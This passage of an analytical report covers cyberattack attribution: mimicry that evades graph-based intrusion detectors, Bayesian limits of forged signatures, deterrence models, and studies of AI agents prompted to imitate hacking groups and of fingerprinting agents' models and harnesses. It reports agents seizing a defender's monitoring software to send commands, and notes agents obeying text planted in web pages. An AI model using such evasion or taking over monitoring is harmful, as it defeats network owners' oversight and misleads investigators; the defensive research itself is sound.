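An attacker can also imitate ordinary activity rather than a particular person. Some intrusion detectors turn a computer's logs into a graph. Each point is a program, a file or a network connection, and each line is an event linking two of them, such as a program opening a file. The detector learns what the graph normally looks like and raises an alarm when part of it looks unusual.

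In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues attacked several such detectors by surrounding the malicious events in the graph with structures taken from normal activity, without changing the attack itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of these detectors, reports that this kind of mimicry evaded every graph-based detector in one study. The review also cites an analysis of simpler alarms, showing that small changes to a command are enough to evade many publicly available detection rules.

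Imitating normal activity is more like hiding than framing someone else. Such activity spans many programs and users, so the attacker has many more behaviours to copy than one who must look like a particular group.

Designers of newer detectors have since tested them against the attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a detector that combines several views of the same events. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 misleading connections to the graph lowered the detector's overall score modestly, and the malicious activity stayed visible.

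*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each type of program normally does and checks whether new activity is consistent with it. Suppose an intruder controls a document viewer and disguises the intrusion with activity copied from a web server. This activity is normal for the computer but strange for a document viewer, so the disguise makes the program look more suspicious. The detector's performance stayed stable when its designers tested it with the attack software that Goyal and colleagues had released.

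However, both teams used an existing attack designed against earlier detectors. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could copy only activity that suits the program they control. This would be harder, because less activity would be suitable, but neither test shows how much harder. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban agree that older evasion methods, which mostly hide rare events among common ones, work less well against detectors that examine each program in context, and they have turned to evading those newer detectors.

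Consistency checks also depend on reliable logs. In the attack by Goyal and colleagues, the logs accurately recorded misleading events. An intruder with enough control over the computer could instead delete or falsify the logs, and a check that compares them with one another might then find nothing wrong.

### Contest programs and state malware

None of the code experiments attacked a classifier trained on a state group's malware. As Simko and colleagues note, contest programs follow no style guide, and nobody expects to maintain them. Each has one known author, whereas state malware can come from a team and include borrowed code or bought tools. A classifier for state malware therefore has to learn the habits of an organisation whose staff may change. The malware's labels are also less certain, because they come from analysts' judgements instead of contest records.

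The compiled programs in the 2018 study were easier to analyse than most malware. The researchers turned off the compiler's optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster, and none of the files were deliberately scrambled.

Dipongkor and colleagues found that code shorter than about 200 tokens, the small units into which a language model divides text, carried too little style for reliable attribution. Many errors also occurred where different developers had solved a problem in nearly the same way. An investigator may have only a short script built from standard commands, which contains little evidence of who wrote it and little style for an imitator to copy.

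Some of these differences make imitation harder in practice than in the experiments. A forger usually cannot submit drafts to an investigator and see a score. Investigators can also look at servers, victims and timing, which the experiments left out. A forger who copies the code perfectly may still get those wrong.

Other differences between the experiments and real attacks favour the forger. Simko's volunteers worked for one session and had no training. A state can assign a team for months, collect the other group's real malware and test a forgery against commercial security products. The team may also need to fool only one important check. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer did not imitate Lazarus's programming style throughout the wiper, but the header they copied still produced a 100 per cent match.

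## What a match is worth when it may be forged

The 100 per cent match between the Olympic Destroyer wiper and Lazarus's malware measured how alike the files were. Investigators needed the probability that Lazarus had made the wiper, which depends on how often such a match comes from somebody else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a few forgers can change the result.

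### Counting the matches

Suppose the electricity company has a classifier for group A. The numbers here are invented. A is behind 10 per cent of the intrusions the company faces, so the prior probability that A is behind an intrusion, before the company looks at the evidence, is 0.1. The classifier recognises 80 per cent of A's intrusions, so its recall, *r*, is 0.8. It also matches 0.5 per cent of other attackers' intrusions because they happen to resemble A's, so its accidental match rate, *f*, is 0.005.

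Of 10,000 intrusions, A carries out 1,000, and the classifier matches 800 of them. Other attackers carry out the remaining 9,000, and it matches 45 of those. A is therefore responsible for 800 of the 845 matches, or 95 per cent.

Now suppose that a share *m* of the other attackers copy A, and that a share *s* of the copies fool the classifier. If *m* is 5 per cent and *s* is one half, there are 450 copies, of which 225 succeed. The remaining 8,550 intrusions produce about 43 accidental matches. A is responsible for 800 of the 1,068 matches, or 75 per cent. One match in four is now attributed to the wrong group, up from one in twenty, although the classifier is the same. A test on ordinary samples would not reveal the difference, because it contains no copies.

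The same calculation works as a formula. The chance that another attacker matches is (1 − *m*)*f* + *ms*, assuming that a copier matches only if the copy works. Dividing A's chance of matching by this gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = *r* / ((1 − *m*)*f* + *ms*)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on A, which are 1 to 9, by the likelihood ratio. Without copying, the ratio is 160 and the odds become about 18 to 1 in favour of A. With copying, the ratio falls to about 27 and the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

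The prior matters as much as the match. The same match would imply a 21 per cent probability that A was responsible if A were behind only 1 per cent of intrusions, and a 96 per cent probability if A were behind half of them.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose the company buys a better classifier that never makes an accidental match, so *f* is zero. The 225 successful forgeries remain, so A is responsible for 800 of 1,025 matches, and confidence in a match rises only from 75 to 78 per cent.

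If *f* is zero, the likelihood ratio is *r*/(*ms*), which is 32 in this example. A classifier with the same recall can exceed this only if it is harder to fool, however well it tells honest samples apart. Even perfect recall would raise confidence only to 82 per cent. The table shows how the ceiling falls as copying becomes more common, assuming half of all copies succeed.

| Share of other attackers who copy A | Confidence after a match, *f* = 0.5% | Confidence after a match, *f* = 0 |
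|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 75% | 78% |
| 20% | 46% | 47% |

DNA evidence has the same problem. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA*, argue that even a small chance of a false positive can greatly reduce the value of a match. If one person in a billion shares a DNA profile, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 tests, the evidence is worth about 1,000 to 1 rather than a billion to 1. A laboratory can estimate its error rate by testing samples of known origin. Nobody can do the same for *m*, because undetected false flags are missing from the record. It is also hard to estimate *s*, because success rates in the imitation experiments ranged from almost zero to more than 80 per cent, depending on the task and the forger.

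A group can also weaken its own signature. If A reads the reports about itself and drops some of its habits, *r* falls. At the APT28 classifier's recall of 0.4, a match in the original example would give a 60 per cent probability that A is guilty, instead of 75 per cent. If A abandoned its old style almost completely and *r* fell to 0.02, a match would lower that probability to 7 per cent, because most intrusions in A's old style would now be forgeries.

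### A second piece of evidence

Investigators usually have more than one sign of who the attacker is. Suppose the company also has a classifier for A's working methods, with the same recall and accidental match rate, and it matches too. If the two signs occur independently, A shows both in 64 per cent of its intrusions, while other attackers show both by accident in about one intrusion in 40,000. If nobody copied A, the two matches would leave almost no doubt that A was responsible.

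When attackers copy A, the value of a second matching sign depends on how many of those who successfully forge the first sign also forge the second. Of the 10,000 intrusions, 640 are A's and match on both signs. If a tenth of the 225 successful forgers also forge the second sign, about 23 forgeries match on both, and confidence that A is responsible is about 97 per cent. If half do, there are about 113 such forgeries and confidence is 85 per cent. If all do, confidence is 74 per cent, slightly below the figure for a single match, because A doesn't always show both signs.

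An analyst who multiplied the two likelihood ratios of 27 would get 99 per cent in all of these cases. That calculation assumes that forging one sign makes an attacker no more likely to forge the other. But a forger who has a sample of A's malware can copy several traits from it at once, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer could with Lazarus's header and wiping routine. The ratios can be multiplied only when an attacker has to forge each sign separately.

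### Why reliance invites copying

So far *m* has been fixed, but attackers choose whether to copy. Imagine a rival who expects retaliation with probability *q* if it attacks undisguised, and who can avoid it by copying A, which succeeds with probability *s*. If the burden of copying is *k*, on a scale where the harm from retaliation is 1, the rival gains by copying when *qs* is greater than *k*. The rival has no reason to copy A's signature unless the defender relies on it, so *m* can rise once the defender does.

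AI could make *k* smaller. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who tells an AI system to write scripts in a known hacking group's style.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do, provides a fuller account. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled one defender facing several possible attackers. The game has two stages:

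1. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike. It knows what it would gain, and it knows that retaliation would cost it 1.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the origin of a possible attack, including the targets, the servers and the style of the code. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal can suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. Misidentification nearly led to a military response in 1998, when the US Department of Defense suspected Iraq of intrusions it had traced to Abu Dhabi. The government sent a strike team there before investigators found that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

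Retaliating against the guilty party brings the defender a benefit *y*, and retaliating against an innocent one brings *y* − 1, which is a loss. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile when the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, that probability must be above 75 per cent. The electricity company in the example would then act on a match if nobody copied A, but would hesitate if 5 per cent of other attackers did.

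The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of guilt, but the prior now depends on how often each attacker chooses to strike. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less fear of retaliation, so they attack more too. The model still has only one equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for policymakers by the same three economists and political scientists, warns that concentrating on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to become more aggressive.

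### Who gets copied

The researchers then allowed one attacker to imitate the others. Other things being equal, this attacker is more likely to copy a group that attacks often, that defenders can easily detect and identify, or that is easy to imitate. Frequent attackers and groups whose attacks investigators usually trace correctly make good cover because the defender has good reason to believe a signal that points to them.

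Improving a classifier's recall for an actor A makes a match with A more convincing. This is a problem for actor-specific defences because it also gives other attackers more to gain by imitating A.

If the imitator always copied the most attractive group, the defender would begin to suspect the imitator whenever the signal pointed to that group. The imitator therefore copies several groups, or copies one group only as often as the disguise remains useful. As copying increases, a match becomes weaker evidence, which eventually makes further copying less attractive.

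Baliga and colleagues point to Russia's attempts to pass as North Korea and Iran, both already notorious for cyberattacks. They suggest that fear of false flags also helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. The calculation also assumes that only one attacker can imitate others. It further assumes that the defender knows how often each attacker strikes and how good the imitator's forgeries are, which real defenders can only guess.

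### When better evidence backfires

Better attribution does not always improve deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States at first sees only whether an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. This signal appears after three-quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of cases with no attack. At equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities.

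American analysts then find a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can spot it in a quarter of its attacks. When the snippet is missing, they have more reason to think the signal is a false alarm, so they retaliate less often when they see only the servers. North Korea now takes a third of its opportunities to attack.

A defender using a precise classifier with low recall, such as the one for APT28, would also be tempted to treat a missing match as a sign that the actor was not involved.

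In another example, confusion between two attackers protects them both. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked, and at first it can deter some attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia. It then learns to detect Israeli attacks it used to miss, but many of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish either country, so both attack whenever they can.

On the other hand, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in the model, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can always identify who carried them out. The researchers even find that, for deterrence alone, a defender who cannot identify an attacker well enough to retaliate is better off not detecting the attack. The electricity company would still want to know that someone was inside its network so it could remove the intruder.

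### Later models and an experiment

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked. In some equilibria the advertising deters attacks, and in another the defender gains by luring the attacker into more attacks. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) examines how two rivals who cannot observe each other's actions perfectly can fall into cycles of conflict.

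Alliances have to combine their members' judgements. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a four-member coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. A low threshold makes the threat more credible but also makes mistaken retaliation more likely. With a threshold of two votes, the coalition responded to real attacks about 92 per cent of the time on average, excluding one scenario in which members voted almost at random. If all four members rely on the same forged signature, their votes count as only one piece of evidence.

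People may not behave as these models predict. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked US military cadets how they would respond to hypothetical attacks. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation when the attacker had used deniable methods, such as cyber operations or proxy groups, but they preferred milder forms of it. Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty, since a government can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out, so their result is not direct evidence about forged signatures. Cadets also do not make these decisions for governments. Still, the result suggests that doubt about responsibility need not lead to inaction.

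### Acting on a doubtful name

The probability needed to justify a response depends partly on how much harm it would do if the name is wrong. A response that brings benefit *B* if A is guilty and harm *H* if A is innocent is worthwhile on average when the probability of guilt is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). The table applies this rule to the electricity company, again with invented values.

| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Confidence needed | One match (75%) | Two matches, half of forgers copy both (85%) | Two matches, a tenth copy both (97%) |
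|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the network for A's other known tools | One-twentieth | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock contractor accounts for a day | Half | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuse A publicly | Four times | 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move staff from the control systems to protect customer records | Ten times | 91% | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows that a purely defensive response can be dangerous, as it was when group B posed as A. The safest measures are useful no matter who the attacker is. They include saving the logs, isolating infected machines, resetting stolen passwords and monitoring systems that A has never attacked.

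A short list of suspects can also help a company prepare. CAPTAIN, the system built by Rani and colleagues, included the right group among its top three suggestions about 74 per cent of the time, well above its success rate when it named only one. A defender can give priority to measures that would work against all three, though about a quarter of the time the attacker was somebody else.

Accusing an attacker can backfire. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled a victim who is unsure whether blame would hurt the attacker. If the attacker can ignore the blame, the victim looks weak, so staying silent can be rational even when the victim knows who is responsible. They give the example of Syria, which did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction. A third party can also break a peace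 between two states by staging an attack that one of them blames on the other.

International law puts much of the risk of a mistake on the state that responds. States may take countermeasures, acts that would normally breach their obligations, to make another state stop a wrongful act and repair the damage. The rule recognising this right is generally considered to reflect customary law, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. But *Countermeasures*, a commentary by the UN's International Law Commission, says a state that acts on its own assessment does so "at its own risk" and may be legally responsible if it was wrong. Countermeasures must also be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. These limits don't apply to unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as reducing diplomatic contacts or withdrawing voluntary aid, so those acts are legally safer when the evidence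 may be forged.

However, Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can undermine deterrence, because the defender may choose it when they would otherwise have used a stronger one. In their model, adding a more destructive option always improves deterrence, but they acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

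They find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, and that the best policy need not be harsher after every signal. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after both a strong signal and a middling one. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), their earlier advice to American policymakers, also recommends retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it is not. If forgers can copy the signals that seem clearest, a defender following this advice needs to judge a signal's clarity by how hard it would be to forge, as well as by how rarely it appears by accident.

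## AI agents told to behave like known hacking groups

Imitating another group is worthwhile only if the effort is less of a burden than the retaliation it is likely to avert. A human team has to study the group's past attacks and suppress its own habits. *Synthetic APTs* replaced this work with a few pages of instructions to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results. The paper concludes that such agents undermine attribution based on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Its data show that the agents behaved much like one another, but nobody tested whether an investigator would have mistaken them for the groups they were imitating.

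### Five personas on two networks

The researchers, most of them at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, wrote a prompt for each of five groups, based on the group's public ATT&CK page. The groups were APT28, APT29, Lazarus, APT44 (also called Sandworm) and APT41, which spies for China and also steals for profit. Each prompt described the group's identity, aims and preferred techniques.

All the attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They also used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. On each network, every persona had the same starting point and objectives, so any difference in behaviour should have come from the persona or from chance.

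One network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines and few internal barriers. The other, which the researchers called the military scenario, imitated a hospital organisation and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure each network, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each persona faced two defenders on each network, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, for a total of 20 runs.

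The researchers counted all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker. On the military network, the defender won nine and one was a draw. Under the paper's rule, an attacker win requires control of the whole domain or at least three machines, but the researchers counted one company-network run as a win for the APT44 agent after it took only two firewalls. On the military network, an APT44 agent also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted that run as a successful defence.

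The layout of the network still mattered far more than the persona. It also determined how much evidence attackers left. Those stopped at the edge of the military network mostly scanned it and guessed passwords, so a defender who stops an intruder early learns little about who it was.

On the company network, the researchers compared each persona's techniques with MITRE's profile of the real group.

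| Persona | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Share | Machines taken from the Claude defender | Machines taken from alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% | 3 | 6 |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% | 6 | 12 |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% | 8 | 10 |

Claude also helped with the measurement by turning the logs of each run into a report with ATT&CK labels. A person then checked each report against the logs.

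### Matching one profile or several

The researchers argue that these shares are high enough for the agents to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". Later in the paper they argue almost the reverse, calling the agents' behaviour "too generic" to tell one group from another. A run covered only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques in the group's profile that were possible on the networks.

Both sets of figures can be correct. The shares in the table measure precision, so they don't account for techniques the agent left out. An agent that uses ten techniques, eight of them in APT29's profile, scores 80 per cent even if it never tries dozens of others in that profile. It gets the same score if many other groups also use those eight techniques.

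A better test would also have scored each persona against the other four profiles. The paper's appendix compares each persona only with its own group, but it lists the techniques in all five profiles, which allows a rough comparison. The Lazarus agents used about 25 techniques from Lazarus's profile, and about 19 of those are also in APT28's. They used at least four more that are in APT28's profile but not in Lazarus's, so they matched APT28 almost as well as the group they were playing. APT28's list is somewhat longer, which raises its score, but an analyst using ATT&CK would have the same unequal lists.

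The researchers did find some differences between personas late in the attacks. They associate APT28 with logging in using stolen password hashes, APT29 with posing as a domain controller to obtain passwords, and APT41 with tampering with login software to capture them. However, each technique also appeared in another persona's runs. The APT44 agent used the first two, for example, and the APT28 agent used the third.

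In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for available services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, they also took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to send commands, which none of the five profiles describes. The model, the harness and the default passwords on that software are more likely explanations for these shared behaviours than the personas.

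Every run used an agent with a persona, so there was no baseline for comparison. If an agent told only to break in had also scored about 70 per cent against APT28's profile, the APT28 prompt would have added little. All five groups are among the best documented in the catalogue, so their long profiles include many techniques that any competent intruder would use.

### Would an investigator have been fooled?

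The researchers did not ask an analyst or a classifier to name the attacker, so they did not measure the share of copies that fool a defence. That share determines how much evidence a match provides. A suitable test would remove the personas from the logs, mix them with logs from agents without personas and from real intrusions, and give them all to analysts who could answer "none of these".

Investigators would also have had other evidence. The agents wrote no custom malware and did not cover their tracks. One APT29 agent sent phishing emails on the military network, without success. The real APT29 is known for staying hidden for months, but a defender noticed one agent imitating it after about two hours because the agent kept guessing passwords. An APT28 agent tried more than 50,000 passwords. ATT&CK lists techniques but not how patiently a group uses them, so an agent can use the listed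 techniques and still behave quite unlike the group. The APT44 prompt mentioned the false flags in Olympic Destroyer, but the paper describes no agent that planted any.

These gaps may not last. The researchers tested one attacking model in one harness, under instructions that did not stress stealth equally for every group. They plan to test prompts and tools that stress it equally. In a preliminary check, they reproduced distinctive behaviour for APT28 and APT29 on a second harness, but two of the paper's co-authors developed that harness, so the check is not an independent replication. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment or published a detailed critique of it.

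The paper declares no competing interests, although Alias Robotics sells security AI and one of the defenders was its own model. That model lost an average of 9.8 machines per run on the company network, compared with 4.6 for Claude. The researchers call the two models strategically equivalent because both lost every run there. These points don't invalidate the logs, but the logs fall well short of showing that attribution collapses.

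### Cheaper copies and attackers who look alike

AI can weaken attribution in two ways. It makes deliberate imitation easier, so more attackers may try it. It also makes unrelated attackers look alike when they use the same models and tools, even if none of them wants to frame anybody. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, an opinion piece from the security company Conscia, describes both effects. It adds that a single group could look different from one victim to the next if its agent takes a new route each time.

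Imitation adds forged matches, while convergence raises the accidental match rate. Convergence may also lower the share of A's intrusions that the classifier recognises, because A's agents no longer follow A's old habits. The table uses the electricity company's invented figures to show how the effects differ. It assumes that convergence lowers recognition from 80 to 60 per cent and raises accidental matches from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with A still behind a tenth of intrusions.

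| Situation | A's intrusions recognised | Accidental matches among others | Other attackers who copy A, with half succeeding | Confidence in A after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 80% | 0.5% | None | 95% |
| Imitation only | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 75% |
| Convergence only | 60% | 5% | None | 57% |
| Both | 60% | 5% | 5% | 48% |

In this example, convergence does more damage than imitation, and it can happen without anyone intending it. It is also easier to guard against, because a classifier that can abstain may do so when the evidence fits many groups equally well. A classifier that must always name a group would tend to pick the one whose profile covers the most common techniques, and that group would then be blamed for AI-driven attacks in general.

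The two effects also partly cancel out. Once A attacks through the same agent as other attackers, it has little distinctive style left to copy. An imitator who follows A's ATT&CK page will reproduce how A worked before A adopted AI.

*Synthetic APTs* is better evidence for convergence than for imitation. The security company Trend Micro has published evidence that AI makes malware easier to copy. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 their company's published analysis of tools used by Earth Alux, an espionage group, and asked it to recreate them. The result resembled the original only as far as the report had described it, and turning it into a working tool still took an expert.

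Flores and colleagues think such copies will confuse only analysts who rely solely on methods or technical traces. They recommend also considering the victims, the infrastructure and the attacker's aims. Trend Micro publishes the kind of report that makes copying possible, so it has an interest in concluding that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risk. Its experiment does support the narrower conclusion that an imitator working from public reports cannot copy what the reports leave out.

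Defenders are automating imitation as well. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that turns a report on an attack into a rehearsal of that attack and runs it without human help. If companies routinely rehearse this way, investigators will find more traces resembling known groups' attacks in systems no attacker has entered. Seqrite had already mistaken a staff phishing test for a Russian campaign.

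### What real attackers have done with AI

Real attackers now use AI widely. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it was safe to assume every threat actor uses it to some extent. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, 177 of them in 2026. AI assisted a human in 197, was partly autonomous in 67 and ran the attack alone in 25. The tracker counts published reports, so it doesn't measure how common these attacks are. If people still make most of the decisions, many of their habits should appear in the attacks.

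Malware may lose its distinctive features sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in November that attackers were using malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. *Synthetic APTs* cites a later Google finding that at least five malware families, linked to APT28 and others, use language models to write code as needed. Such code can differ from victim to victim, which leaves analysts fewer repeated passages to compare.

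Attackers are also starting to share whole agent systems. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* described intrusions that used ARTEX and similar systems built for security testing. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that a separate Chinese-speaking individual scanned for weaknesses with the same system used in a campaign against Taiwan.

PentAGI is a free agent system for security testing that attackers also use. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that CyberXero, a Russian-speaking criminal who sells access to hacked networks, used it. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google has also seen PentAGI in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on targets across Asia. An analyst who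 treated PentAGI as CyberXero's signature could easily blame the wrong attacker for those attacks.

Investigators have still told some of these attackers apart, largely because the attackers were careless. The security company SOCRadar found CyberXero through a working folder that the hacker had left open on the internet, which contained records of sessions with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on four groups that used the same two families of models between May and August. Three of the groups worked in Chinese, Russian and Indonesian respectively, and the fourth used both Spanish and English. CrowdStrike could study how each group used the models because none of them had closed its servers to outsiders. The Chinese-speaking group and the Spanish-and-English-speaking group had built much more sophisticated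 harnesses than the other two. The four groups' intrusions might have looked similar to victims who could see only their own networks.

The evidence was thinner in the case Google announced on 16 November 2026, which its analysts believe was the first attack run by AI from beginning to end. The system compared versions of widely used software from before and after security updates to work out what the updates had fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on machines that had not installed them. Google named no group or state. According to Otto, Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, including a note telling the user where to enter the passwords for AI services.

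Such a note is better evidence than a stray comment, since somebody wrote it for a Russian-speaking reader. But software can change hands, so that reader may not have carried out this attack. Russian comments are also easier to fake than they used to be. Native speakers caught Lazarus because its Russian was bad, and a current language model would probably have corrected the mistakes.

No government or security company appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which attackers used AI to copy another group's methods and frame it. The closest known example is the AI-generated video about the attack on French refrigeration equipment, but in that case NoName057(16) was taking credit for somebody else's attack. As with older false flags, the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

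Convergence in the agents' behaviour removes clues about who directed an attack but leaves clues about the software that carried it out. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) therefore treats the model, the harness and the people behind the attack as separate targets for attribution.

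## Recognising the AI model behind an agent's actions

If an AI agent breaks into the electricity company's network, the company can ask which model chose the agent's actions, which harness carried them out, which operator set the agent to work, and whose instruction it was following. Answering one question may not answer the others. The four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied in 2026 all used the same two families of models, so the company could not have told those groups apart by identifying the model. The instruction may also have come from someone other than the operator, because an agent can obey text that somebody else planted in a web page it reads.

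An agent's model and harness both affect how it behaves. Between May and November 2026, six research teams tested whether that behaviour reveals which model and harness an agent is using. The patterns they looked for are called a model fingerprint. Finding the operator takes other kinds of evidence.

### Watching an agent browse

Anyone who runs a website can record what a visitor does on it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record reveals the model behind a browsing agent. The researchers ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot of the page and turns its decisions into clicks and keystrokes. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script added to the pages recorded every click, scroll,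 keystroke and page change, and when each happened.

The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, including the wait before the first action, how much the pauses between actions varied, how far the agent scrolled, how widely its clicks were spread, and how often it pressed keys such as Enter instead of typing text. They trained a classifier on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter. Its average F1 across the 14 models was between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The study's headline figure of 96 per cent is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest result was 45 per cent, for a small Chinese model on one of the shopping sets.

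Timing was the strongest clue, because models differ in how long they take to decide on each step and in how much that time varies. Skill made no measurable difference, and one model that answered only 3 per cent of a set of questions correctly was still among the easiest to recognise. Longer visits made recognition much easier. The average F1 score rose from 27 per cent after ten recorded events to 56 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100, so a defender who blocks an agent quickly will learn little about its model.

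A website can also examine how a visitor connects. Before a page loads, the browser and the server set up an encrypted connection through a handshake, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. It then sends headers, short lines of text that describe the browser and the purpose of each request.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined these clues with timing, mouse movements and keystrokes. They built a small website and sent six agents to it 30 times each. Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source frameworks running the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The other three, built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, each ran its maker's own model. The researchers also recorded human visitors and three conventional web crawlers.

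Browser Use and Skyvern preferred a different encryption method from the other four agents, probably because of the machines they ran on. In 89 per cent of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost identical at the network level but differed in how they moved the mouse and typed. A simple classifier that used all the evidence identified the six agents, the humans and the crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy.

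That figure is for recognising whole agents, and gives little information about recognising models. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern shared a model, so the differences between them must have come mainly from their harnesses or the computers they ran on. The Claude agent ran only on Claude, so these data don't show how much of its fingerprint came from the model. If the encryption preference does depend on the computer, an operator could change it by moving the agent to a different computer.

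### A new harness, a new fingerprint

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the effect of the harness by running six of their models again in Browser Use, which gives the model the text of a page as well as a picture of it. Classifiers trained and tested in the same harness had an F1 of 80 to 83 per cent. Classifiers trained in one harness and tested in the other had an F1 of 10 to 21 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among six models. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the F1 to between 74 and 81 per cent.

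The classifier had therefore learned what each model does in a particular harness. To recognise an intruder's model, a defender using this method would need samples of that model in the intruder's harness. The defender may have none, because some attackers write their own harnesses, as two of CrowdStrike's groups did. An attacker can also hide a model from the classifier by changing harness, without imitating another model.

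The fingerprint also changed with the website. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions had an F1 of 30 per cent on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon had 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Changing the software that served the models lowered scores much less. In a test with three models, classifiers trained under one serving program still reached 83 or 84 per cent under another. The researchers did not vary the hardware, which could also affect timing.

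Since harnesses affect behaviour so strongly, a defender can try to recognise the harness itself. The researchers behind *Say Shibboleth* did this with honeypots, decoy systems that invite attack so defenders can study the attackers. One decoy posed as the control system for a fleet of computers. It tested three habits of a harness:

- Some harnesses blank out part of anything that looks like a password before the model reads it. The decoy's log contained three false credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two popular harnesses, each masked a different selection, while OpenCode and Claude Code masked none. When the agent tried to use a credential, its form showed what the harness had done to it.
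- Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow command. The decoy left one request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded whether the harness gave up, and when.
- When a model asks for several checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one by one. The decoy could see whether the requests overlapped.

The researchers derived their rules in advance from the harnesses' source code. Across the four harnesses, the rules identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs. The evidence was conclusive in fewer than half of the runs. In most of the others it only favoured one harness, because the model could have produced the same evidence itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran with only one model, so its results cannot separate the harness from that model.

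### Setting the agent a test

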